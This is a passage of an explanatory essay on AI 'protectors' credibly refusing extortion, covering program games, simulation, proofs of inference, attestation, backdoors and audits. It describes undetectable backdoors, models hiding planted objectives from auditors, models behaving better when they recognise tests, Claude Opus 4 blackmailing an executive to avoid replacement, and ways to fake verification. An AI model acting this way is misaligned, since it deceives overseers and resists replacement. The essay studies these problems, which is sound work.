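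A rival that runs an unconditional refuser avoids these problems, because the refuser never needs to look at the rival.

### Extortion as a program game

Suppose the protector can submit one of three programs. Refuse turns down every threat, and Concede gives in to every threat. Concede-only-to-a-bound-rival reads the rival's code and gives in only if the rival is bound, meaning that its program always makes the threat and carries it out if refused, regardless of the protector's program.

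The rival can also choose among three programs. Never-threaten does nothing. Threaten-if-it-will-concede reads the protector's code and threatens only if the protector would give in. Always-threaten-and-carry-out is the bound rival. Each cell of the table lists the rival's payoff first, then the protector's.

| Protector's program | Never-threaten | Threaten-if-it-will-concede | Always-threaten-and-carry-out |
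|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −500, −10,000 |
| Concede | 0, 0 | +1,000, −1,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |
| Concede-only-to-a-bound-rival | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +1,000, −1,000 |

The protector's program Refuse and the rival's program Threaten-if-it-will-concede form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side would do better by switching programs. Against Refuse, the rival gets 0. It would also get 0 from Never-threaten and would lose 500 by always threatening. Because the rival threatens only a protector that will concede, the protector loses nothing by refusing and could not do better. The rival reads the protector's code, sees that a threat would fail and makes none.

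But Concede-only-to-a-bound-rival and Always-threaten-and-carry-out also form an equilibrium. The rival gets 1,000 and would get 0 from either of its other programs. The protector loses 1,000 and would lose 10,000 if it switched to Refuse. The rival extorts the protector every time, even though both programs are completely open. The table has two more equilibria. The protector is safe in one (Refuse with Never-threaten) and extorted in the other (Concede with Always-threaten-and-carry-out). Open code therefore makes deterrence possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the outcome may depend on which side fixes its program first.

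If the protector chooses Concede-only-to-a-bound-rival instead of Refuse, a rival that sees this choice will submit Always-threaten-and-carry-out, because binding itself is then worth 1,000. Yet Concede-only-to-a-bound-rival weakly dominates Refuse, since it does at least as well against each of the rival's programs and loses 9,000 less against the bound rival. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, argues that a player who is unsure what the others will submit should never choose a weakly dominated strategy. A protector that followed this advice would drop Refuse and give the rival a reason to bind itself.

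The comparison also depends on which programs are in the table. As Glass notes, no strategy is dominant among all possible strategies, because somebody can always write one that recognises a particular opponent and treats it differently. For example, a rival could threaten every protector except one that refuses unconditionally, and do the harm if the protector refuses. Against this rival, Refuse loses nothing, while Concede-only-to-a-bound-rival loses 1,000 if it treats the rival as bound and 10,000 if it does not. A protector that expects such rivals has a reason to prefer Refuse, the simpler program.

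### When looking costs something

So far we have assumed that reading the code is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it is about to do. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would defect too often for Alice to trust it, so she walks away.

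Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which allows Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and see whether it will cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by defecting. So in equilibrium neither side can be sure in advance what the other will do. If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice expects to earn 25(1 − d) − 100d thousand dollars by trusting it blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 thousand by simulating first. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, and $150,000 by defecting if Alice trusts it blindly. It is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when she trusts it blindly one time in six, so she simulates the other five times.

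Both sides gain from this. Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, whereas before they both made nothing. But the bad equilibrium still exists. If Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice doesn't gain enough from simulating to cover its cost, so she walks away without doing it.

If the programmer charged Alice $1,000 to simulate Bobble, Bobble would defect 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times in six. She simulates just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the fee does not change how often that is.

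The same reasoning gives the most that a rival would give up to inspect a protector. Suppose the rival that always carries out its threats thinks the chance of a concession is one half. Without looking, it would threaten and gain 250 on average. If it looked first, it would threaten only conceders and gain 500 on average, so looking is worth up to 250. Looking is worth about 333 if the rival puts the chance at one third, its deterrence threshold, but only 10 at one in a hundred, so a rival that already believes the protector will refuse has little reason to check. Looking spares true refusers, because the rival no longer threatens them by mistake, but it can harm conceders. A rival that put the chance of a concession at one in five would threaten no one if it could not look. If it could look by giving up less than 200, it would do so and then threaten every conceder it found.

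Kovařík and colleagues prove that a simulator always simulates if it is paid more than simulation costs. The simulated player then commits to a move first, and the simulator chooses its best response. If simulation is too expensive, nobody uses it and the original game is unchanged. If simulation is free or has a cost, every equilibrium of the original game in which neither side randomises survives. In the running example, the equilibrium in which the rival threatens and the protector concedes is one of these, so the mere possibility of inspection does not remove it. A subsidy removes it because the rival then always simulates, so the protector effectively moves first, chooses to refuse and faces no threat.

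Kovařík and colleagues describe a small game that closely resembles the protector's position. The simulator chooses between two rows and the simulated player between two columns. The simulator's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simulated player does better with Left whichever row the simulator chooses. Without simulation, it therefore plays Left and the simulator plays Down, which gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. If the simulator always simulates first, the simulated player can commit to Right. The simulator sees this and plays Up, which gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2. The simulator would therefore prefer to be unable to simulate. A protector that refuses to give in to threats likewise gains by committing to a response that it would rather not make.

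Being simulated does not always help a player. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can harm both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated one keeping something private. For example, a protector's code might reveal where the humans are or how it guards them, so the protector may prefer not to work with any AI that can read it. In some games, the best outcome for both players requires simulation to be possible but to use some of the simulator's resources.

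Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always responds in its own best interest to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that would hurt it. They acknowledge that this limits how widely these results apply. The bound rival in the extortion table violates the assumption because it keeps threatening after it has read the refuser's code, so subsidising its inspection would achieve nothing.

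### When the rival can see the odds but not the outcome

A protector might choose at random, using a source of randomness that no rival can predict. A rival that simulated it would then learn the odds but not the choice. For example, knowing that a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal odds doesn't help a rival beat it, unless the rival can also predict the robot's random numbers and so win every round.

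*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomisation the simulator cannot predict undoes the benefit of simulation in the trust game. Its version of the game uses slightly different numbers. Alice can lend $100,000, cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection moves the whole $100,000 to Bob, and simulating Bob's robot costs Alice $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could instead send one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can lower the rate to 85 per cent, where her expected gain from lending just covers the cost of simulating. Once she has simulated the robot, that $2,000 is already spent, so she will still lend if it cooperates about 83 per cent of the time. But at that rate her expected gain no longer covers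 the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating, and without simulation she does not lend.

They prove more generally that learning the odds does not help in any game where the simulated player can see the other's move before it acts. This applies to a protector, which sees the threat before it answers. The result is less damaging for deterrence than for trust, because a protector that refuses threats doesn't need to make the rival better off, and the equilibrium in which it refuses and the rival makes no threat exists even without simulation.

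A protector would still be tempted as Bob is. Because it cares about the humans, it would want to concede sometimes, in case a threat does come. It could do so up to the deterrence threshold of a rival that always follows through, but that would invite threats from rivals that bluff.

Knowing the odds is useful in some other settings. If Alice can also make a smaller, safer loan, she will switch to it once the reliability of Bob's robot falls below about 88 per cent. It is then worth paying to learn the odds, and both sides profit if the price is low enough. Hiding the random outcome can even be better than full predictability when the simulated player needs some privacy. This suggests that a protector might do well to make its refusals entirely predictable while guarding the humans at unpredictable times and places.

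### What language models do with visible code

For a long time, real programs were bad at reading each other's code. Glass recalls a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament where each program received its opponent's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. Language models can now read a program and predict roughly what it will do.

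Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and class names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced every name with a meaningless string. Prompting a model to reason step by step could help a lot, and raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

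Suppose a rival reads a protector's code and has an 88 per cent chance of judging it correctly, errs equally often about refusers and conceders, and began by thinking the two equally likely. If it concludes that the protector is a refuser, its estimate of the chance of a concession falls from 50 to 12 per cent. This is low enough to deter the rival that always follows through, which is deterred when that chance is below one third, but far too high to deter a rival that bluffs for 10. The rival would also mistake a true refuser for a conceder 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is just short of the 91 per cent or so that makes refusing a better policy than conceding in the running example.

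The estimate is probably too pessimistic for a simple refusal policy, which would be easier to read than most of the 239 programs. Models have also improved a lot since the test. But nobody had written the test programs to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other side. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous round, then wrote a Python program to play a ten-move game. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each match ten times.

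The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They and the plain score-maximisers took moderate advantage of the cooperative agents, which mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's past actions. When the researchers modelled a population in which the more successful types of agent spread, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable, so visible code did not reliably eliminate deception.

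The agents' programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less in later rounds, when they relied more on the history of play. If rivals behave similarly, open code would matter most when a rival first meets a protector.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four games in which cooperation costs the individual but benefits the group. When the models played once with nothing to support cooperation, they always defected. Of the four remedies tested, the most effective were contracts that made payments depend on what each player did, and mediators to which the players could hand over their decisions. The mediator's full plan was public, so the players knew what it would do in every case before they chose it. This resembles a program game, where each player can inspect the rule it will face.

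Glass used short texts in ordinary English as people's strategies instead of code. In each encounter, Claude Opus 4.6 read two strategies and applied one of them to decide whether to share a sum of money equally with the other or take all of it. The strategy being applied could take the other's text into account. Each of the nine strategies was applied once to every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. The strategy that shared with whoever would share with it came first with 59.1 points. The one that always shared came eighth with 48.1. The one that always took came last with 40.4, because every strategy except the one that always shared took from it.

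GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 in 78. Different models can therefore mostly agree on what a readable policy implies, though their agreement doesn't prove they are right. They disagreed on subtle cases, such as whether a strategy that shares with kind-sounding texts is helping exploiters. A player lost about five times as much when another player wrongly judged it unworthy of sharing as when it shared unnecessarily itself. The imbalance is larger for protectors. A refuser loses 10,000 if a bound rival mistakes it for a conceder, which is a good reason to write a refusal policy in the plainest possible terms.

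Duclaux and colleagues found that programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more when they had more information about each other. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same information to collude.

These experiments show that language models can read strategies well enough to adjust to them. None of the experiments included a threat to hurt somebody unless a protector paid, so they did not test whether a model that reads a refusal policy would stop making threats.

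### From short programs to neural networks

The theory works best for programs a few lines long, but the AI systems that might act as protectors are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of learned parameters. A rival that had all of these parameters would have the complete source of the protector's behaviour, but could not read a refusal policy from them as it could from a line of code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's parameters into another takes too much computing power, and that the parameters have no clear meaning by themselves, since different sets can produce the same behaviour. Cooper and colleagues add that proving things about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible.

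Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write strategies as ordinary code, which other models can read and respond to. They report success in some simple coordination games and in a game where players gather food together on a grid. A protector could likewise publish a short program that handles threats. The rival would still need to know that this program, and not the network that wrote it, controls what the protector hands over.

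A rival that does not understand the protector's network can still run a copy, threaten it and see what happens. Suppose the copy responds to a test exactly as the protector would respond to a real threat, and each run is independent. If the protector conceded at least a third of the time, the chance of eight refusals in a row would be less than one in twenty. To be equally confident that it concedes to fewer than one threat in a hundred, the rival would need about 300 refusals in a row.

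Those refusals would all be responses to one threat, worded one way. A neural network may refuse a demand in one wording and give in to it in another, or after a long conversation, or when the threat comes with a clever argument that the policy does not apply. A rival with its own copy can try as many versions as it has the time and computing power to run, without carrying out any harm and without the protector knowing. If it finds one that works, it can use that version on the real protector, and its earlier failures, even hundreds of them, will not deter it.

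## Can refusal be faked?

Reading or running a protector's code helps a rival only if the code is really the protector's. A pretender, an AI that looks like a refuser but would concede, has good reason to show rivals a refuser's code instead of its own. Rivals leave it alone while they believe it is a refuser, and if one threatens it anyway, it concedes and loses 1,000, while a true refuser would lose 10,000.

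An AI that would give in to threats can fake refusal by showing the rival one model and running another. It can also run the model it showed, but inside a larger system that can overrule the model's answers. Or it can show the model it runs, with no larger system around it, if that model has a hidden exception under which it gives in.

### Is the copy genuine?

Some writers on conflict between very capable AIs expect these systems to copy themselves and let others inspect the copies until they are satisfied. In an online discussion, a reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine. One of the idea's proponents agreed that the case for optimism can be overstated, and knew of no work on games between programs that explains how an agent could get good evidence that it has another's actual code. The proponents had assumed that very capable AIs would solve the practical problems, but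 such AIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

Other readers noted that the protector could let a rival read its code directly from the machine it was communicating from. But that machine might hold an altered copy of a stronger system that was running elsewhere. The rival would have to keep track of every copy, including any that were switched off. If there were a third party that both sides trusted, it could run the protector on its own server.

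Engineers have two partial answers, hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of inference. (Inference means running a trained model to get an answer.)

Attestation relies on a secret key that a chip maker builds into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The rival sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The rival then checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has inspected. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes schemes from Google and Anthropic in which the machine receives the keys to encrypted material only if its fingerprints match. Anthropic announced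 its scheme in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025).

Attestation adds little computing overhead and works with very large models. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for typical language-model queries. Attestation gives a rival evidence that a chip holding a genuine key started this software. As Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, the rival has to trust the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and its protection against leaks.

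The rival also has to trust whoever has the machine. The operator would usually own the hardware that produces the protector's attestation reports, and noze notes that NVIDIA leaves physical attacks out of scope. In October 2025, the paper TEE.fail reported extracting attestation keys from fully updated machines with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that is not running.

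### Proving which model gave an answer

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a system that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. This kind of proof, called a proof of inference, does not depend on the chip.

The method starts by replacing the model with an exact integer version, because a proof needs a function with one right answer. Ordinary chips round numbers in ways that depend on the order of the additions, so the same model can give different answers on different runs. The developer then commits to the model's weights (its learned parameters) by publishing a hash of them. Anyone with the weights can recompute the hash, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that match it. Next, the server runs the model and records the intermediate numbers. For a model with about 32 billion parameters and a text of 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments),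 the record has about 600 billion entries. If the server ran the model correctly, these entries satisfy a long list of equations.

Checking every equation would take as much work as running the model, so the proof system combines them into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if all the equations hold. If even one fails, the polynomial is zero at only a tiny fraction of points, so its value at a random point almost certainly exposes the error. The server cannot prepare for that point, because it depends on a hash of the record the server has already committed to. Finally, the checker opens random parts of the record to confirm that the server used the one it committed to. Under standard assumptions about the hash, Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 10^31 per attempt.

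The checker still needs the right commitment, the whole input, and a random number that it chooses itself, and the server must not control any of these. Anyone can recompute the commitment if the weights are public. The input must include any instructions that the server placed before the prompt. The random number fixes the random choices in the reply. If a pretender secretly put "give in if the threat looks real" in front of the rival's message, the proof would be for a different input and the checker would reject it.

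Such proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters, and one proof took 388 seconds. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. This is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and the request costs 6.4 cents. Each proof is 106 to 477 MiB, and one processor core can check it in under a minute. But the system suits only models with public weights, because someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the weights from them.

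Anthropic's FlashProve, published in November 2026, hides the weights and handles a much larger model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active per token. On one high-end chip, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The overhead was about 72 times the chip time of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

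FlashProve is a research prototype with several limits, according to Infobae. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens and can prove replies only from an integer version of the model that always picks the most likely next token. Its developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter reply, so a rival that saw "I refuse" could not rule out that the full reply was "I refuse unless they would otherwise die".

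A rival that already has the protector's weights can use checks that need less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses some of the numbers the model computes internally into a short code, which a checker can compare with the results from its own copy. In its tests, the method caught every changed model and prompt. *Maverick* (2026), unrelated to Meta's model of that name, moves the checking to the client, so the server does no work beyond running the model.

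Spot checks take even less work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that random sampling has to catch a covert cheat only once. This makes it a strong safeguard against someone who must cheat thousands of times to gain anything, such as a company that serves a cheaper model than it advertises. But an AI that is faking refusal needs to cheat only once, so it could run the model it claims to run for years, pass every spot check, and switch models when a serious threat arrived.

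An AI could prove which model wrote its earlier replies, then switch to a model that gives in when a threat arrives. Proof of which model answered the threat would reveal the switch, but only after the rival had its concession. Deterrence depends on what the rival believes before it makes the threat, so the rival also needs a reason to expect that the same model will answer.

### A true model that something else can overrule

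A rival that checks a proof of inference learns that somebody has a correct record of the committed model producing the reply, but Song states that the proof does not show which machine ran what. A protector could run the committed model, obtain a refusal and a valid proof of it, and let another program hand over the computing capacity. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes the same problem with two robots, where reading a program does not help unless somebody has verified that its output controls the button.

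Attestation has a similar gap, because the fingerprints cover the software on one machine, while the password for the power grid may be stored on another or known to an engineer. Many real protectors would belong to a company or government whose staff could give in even if the AI refused. A rival that knew this might send its demand to the staff instead.

Song's system has two features that make this worse for a rival, though both suit the commercial providers for whom Song designed it. First, it keeps the provider's hidden instructions secret. A rival could confirm that the instructions had not changed since the provider committed to them, but not whether they tell the model to give in to grave threats. Second, the system checks only a random sample of the work, which reduces the effort of proving. With the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every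 reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the effort of proving by a factor of 6.6. Even then, the check could miss a change to a single word, which may be enough to turn a refusal into a concession. A rival therefore needs a system that checks every token, as Solberg's does.

One way to rule out a second system that could overrule the protector is to inspect everything that runs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that would capture evidence of every model run and tie it to specific hardware and a specific time. Inspectors could then confirm that a data centre ran only listed models and scaffolds (the software around a model). To prevent evasion, the proposal adds isolation from outside networks, accounting for the centre's computing resources, memory wipes and repeated computation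 on several different trusted machines. A protector that accepted all this could give good evidence that no other system in the building was able to overrule it, but the rival would still have to consider systems elsewhere.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that even if an AI rebuilt itself so that others could read it, they would need substantial resources to check that it had not changed something in its surroundings beforehand. An AI faking refusal might, for instance, have already told a human ally to pay if a certain threat came.

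### Exceptions that no inspection can find

Even if the rival has the true model and knows that nothing can overrule it, the model may still give in to some threats. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no efficient inspection can find such an exception.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is about classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model that contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can make a tiny change to any application that reverses the model's decision. The paper's two main theorems differ in how much of the model the bank can see.

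The black-box theorem covers a bank that can only put inputs into the model and look at the outputs. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If so, every training method has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can distinguish from the honest one. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The backdoor opens only for inputs with a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with the backdoored model's full description. However, someone reading that description might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

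The white-box theorem covers a bank that sees the entire network, all its weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that produces a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company follows the method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

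Neither theorem shows that a particular large language model has a backdoor, or that every such model could have one invisible to someone who can read all its weights. The white-box result concerns small networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers of modern models train all the layers. The paper left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The black-box result applies to any model, but only against inspectors who cannot look inside it.

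The theorems also describe an exception that only someone with the key can trigger. The model would still refuse an ordinary threat from a rival without the key. A developer might keep the key to make the protector give in when a threat looked serious, which would be another way of overruling the model. A rival that had secretly taken part in the training could be worse, because it could make a protector that sincerely refuses threats concede whenever it liked, and the protector might never know why.

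Goldwasser and colleagues considered several remedies. If the bank supplies the random numbers and the company proves that it ran the training correctly, the company cannot tamper with the training. This works when the company provides only computing power, but they leave open the harder case where it also provides the expertise. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since they show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. Adding random noise to inputs can block a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes to the inputs can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

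### What audits have found

If an ordinary threat can trigger the exception, a rival that searches hard enough may find it. Researchers have practised this kind of search on models in which they had planted hidden aims.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that found the aim could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, which is all that most rivals could do with a protector.

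Automated auditors did worse on the same model. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reported that an AI agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of its attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours that the models did not admit to when asked. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and audits were harder when they had trained the model more thoroughly not to confess.

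Suppose a rival initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be a refuser or a pretender, and that the audit never wrongly flags a true refuser. If an audit that catches 13 per cent of pretenders finds nothing, the rival's estimate of the chance of a concession falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent. With a 42 per cent catch rate, it falls to about 37 per cent, still just above the deterrence threshold of one third. With a catch rate of three in four, it would fall to 20 per cent, though four teams are far too few to establish such a rate. None of these audits tested for a willingness to give in to threats, and a rival would know better than the teams did what it was looking for.

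### Models that recognise a test

A rival that runs its own copy of the AI can make hundreds of sham threats, and the copy may refuse them all. These refusals are good evidence only if the copy treats a sham threat like a real one.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

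Some models also behave better when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked in a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. This comparison alone cannot show that the belief caused the difference. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered how much the models reasoned about being tested, and the models secretly broke rules less often when they reasoned about it more.

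Suppose a protector had a gap of this size, refusing 93.5 per cent of the threats it took for tests and only 45 per cent of those it took for real. A rival that ran tests would estimate a 6.5 per cent chance of a concession, far below its threshold of one third, and would leave the protector alone. A rival that somehow measured the response to real threats would find a 55 per cent chance and threaten it. So a protector that recognises tests can appear to refuse threats reliably when it often concedes to real ones, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

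A protector will also look more willing to give in than it is if it refuses real threats but plays along with tests it takes for harmless exercises. The rival will then make a real threat, the protector will refuse, and the humans will suffer.

### How many pretenders can hide among refusers?

Suppose a rival that always carries out its threats faces a group of AIs that all look like refusers. If a fraction s of them are pretenders that always concede, the rival estimates the chance of a concession as s. Threats are not worth making as long as s is below one third, so if one AI in five is a pretender, the rival threatens none of them. The pretenders are then as safe as the true refusers, but only because the true refusers are in the group.

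This arrangement is fragile. Pretenders and refusers do equally well when nobody threatens them, but a rival will occasionally make a threat by mistake, and then a refuser loses 10,000 and a pretender loses 1,000. Developers who looked only at their own losses would therefore prefer to build pretenders. The share of pretenders would rise past one third, and rivals would start making threats deliberately. Even then, a pretender would lose less from each threat than a refuser, so no developer would have a reason to switch back alone.

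The tolerable share is smaller when many protectors run the same model. In that case one threat can reveal how all of them will respond. If the first copy refuses, the rival loses 500 and stops. If it concedes, the rival can go on to collect 1,000 from every other copy. With N copies, making the first threat pays when

1,000 × N × s > 500 × (1 − s),

where s is now the rival's estimate of the chance that the shared model is a pretender. This simplifies to s > 1/(1 + 2N).

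| Protectors running the same model | Chance of a pretender above which the first threat pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

The calculation assumes that each copy would concede once and that the developer could not correct the model after the first concession. If the developer could correct it quickly, the threshold would stay closer to one third. Still, a model that protects people in a hundred places needs much stronger evidence than one that protects people in one place. The first refusal would show that all the copies refuse, but the humans in one place would suffer the threatened harm.

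The risks from different ways of faking also combine. Suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance of substitution, a 20 per cent chance that something can overrule the model, and a 20 per cent chance of a hidden exception. If these are independent and any one of them leads to a concession, the chance of a concession is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A flawless proof that the shown model is the one answering lowers this to 36 per cent, and the rival still threatens. The chance falls to 20 per cent, below the threshold, only when the protector also removes the doubt about overruling. Once substitution has been ruled out, better cryptography for that problem would do nothing for the humans, who would benefit more from even a rough check on the largest remaining doubt.

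### A true refuser that cannot prove it

If rivals believe that an AI is only pretending to refuse threats, they will threaten it as often as they would an AI that gives in, even though it will still refuse. A rival that carries out its threats also loses, so both sides would gain if the AI could prove that its refusal is sincere.

For purely technical reasons, an honest protector may be unable to prove that its refusal is genuine. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic against the integer model that FlashProve proves. None of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This was not evidence of cheating, because the two kinds of arithmetic give different results. But an honest protector using ordinary arithmetic could not pass the exact test, so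 it would have to run the integer version instead, with some loss of quality. The integer version of Solberg's 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3 per cent of positions. On some inputs it has no defined output, and an honest server then has to abort without giving a proof.

Rivals cannot assume that an AI without a proof is faking as long as AIs that would truly refuse threats often fail to produce one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same problem in agreements between states. A failed check may result from cheating, a random hardware error or faulty checking software, and cheaters can blame a malfunction. If inspectors treat every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement.

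A refuser could convince rivals that it is sincere by making a sacrifice that no pretender would make, but it would lose more that way than by giving in to every threat. Suppose three rivals would each threaten it once if they doubted it, without learning from each other. A refuser that they doubted would lose 30,000, while a pretender that they doubted would give in and lose 3,000. If the refuser publicly destroyed 5,000 worth of its own computing capacity, the rivals could conclude that it was sincere, because a pretender would rather lose the 3,000. But a protector that gave in to all three threats would also have lost only 3,000, so the sacrifice defeats the purpose of the policy. The refuser needs evidence that it can produce with little loss and that a pretender would find difficult to fake.

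### Which claims are easiest to check

The easiest way to provide this kind of evidence is to make a narrower claim. For example, a short program could control the transfer of computing capacity and release it only to a fixed list of recipients that excludes the rival. The rival could read the program in minutes and prove that no threat, however worded, would make it release anything to the rival. Attestation can confirm that this program is the one running, because its fingerprint covers only a few lines of code.

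*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the general point that outsiders can best understand a commitment when a simple automatic mechanism carries it out, separately from the rest of the agent's thinking. The rival still has to confirm that nobody can edit the list or get at the computing capacity another way, but it can do this by checking locks and passwords, without understanding the protector's mind.

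The drawback is that the program can't distinguish extortion from trade. It would refuse an honest buyer that was not on the list just as it would refuse an extortionist. If the developer adds an exception for ordinary trade, a large network will probably have to judge what qualifies, and the rival can then direct its arguments at that network.

A network with a known commitment, which must give a proof with every reply, is harder to vouch for. The rival can establish which model answered and its whole input, but not how the model will answer a threat that nobody has made yet.

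The hardest claim to prove is that a large network has a general disposition to refuse, whatever the threat and however the rival phrases it. Nobody can locate the disposition within the network, and tests cover only the threats that someone thought of. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* illustrates the difficulty with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped the connections between these neurons but, after years of trying to emulate the worm, still do not understand most of how they work. Dividing a network into parts that a rival can examine separately may not help much, since an AI could use a trustworthy-looking part for an underhand purpose.

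## Can an AI remove its own power to concede?

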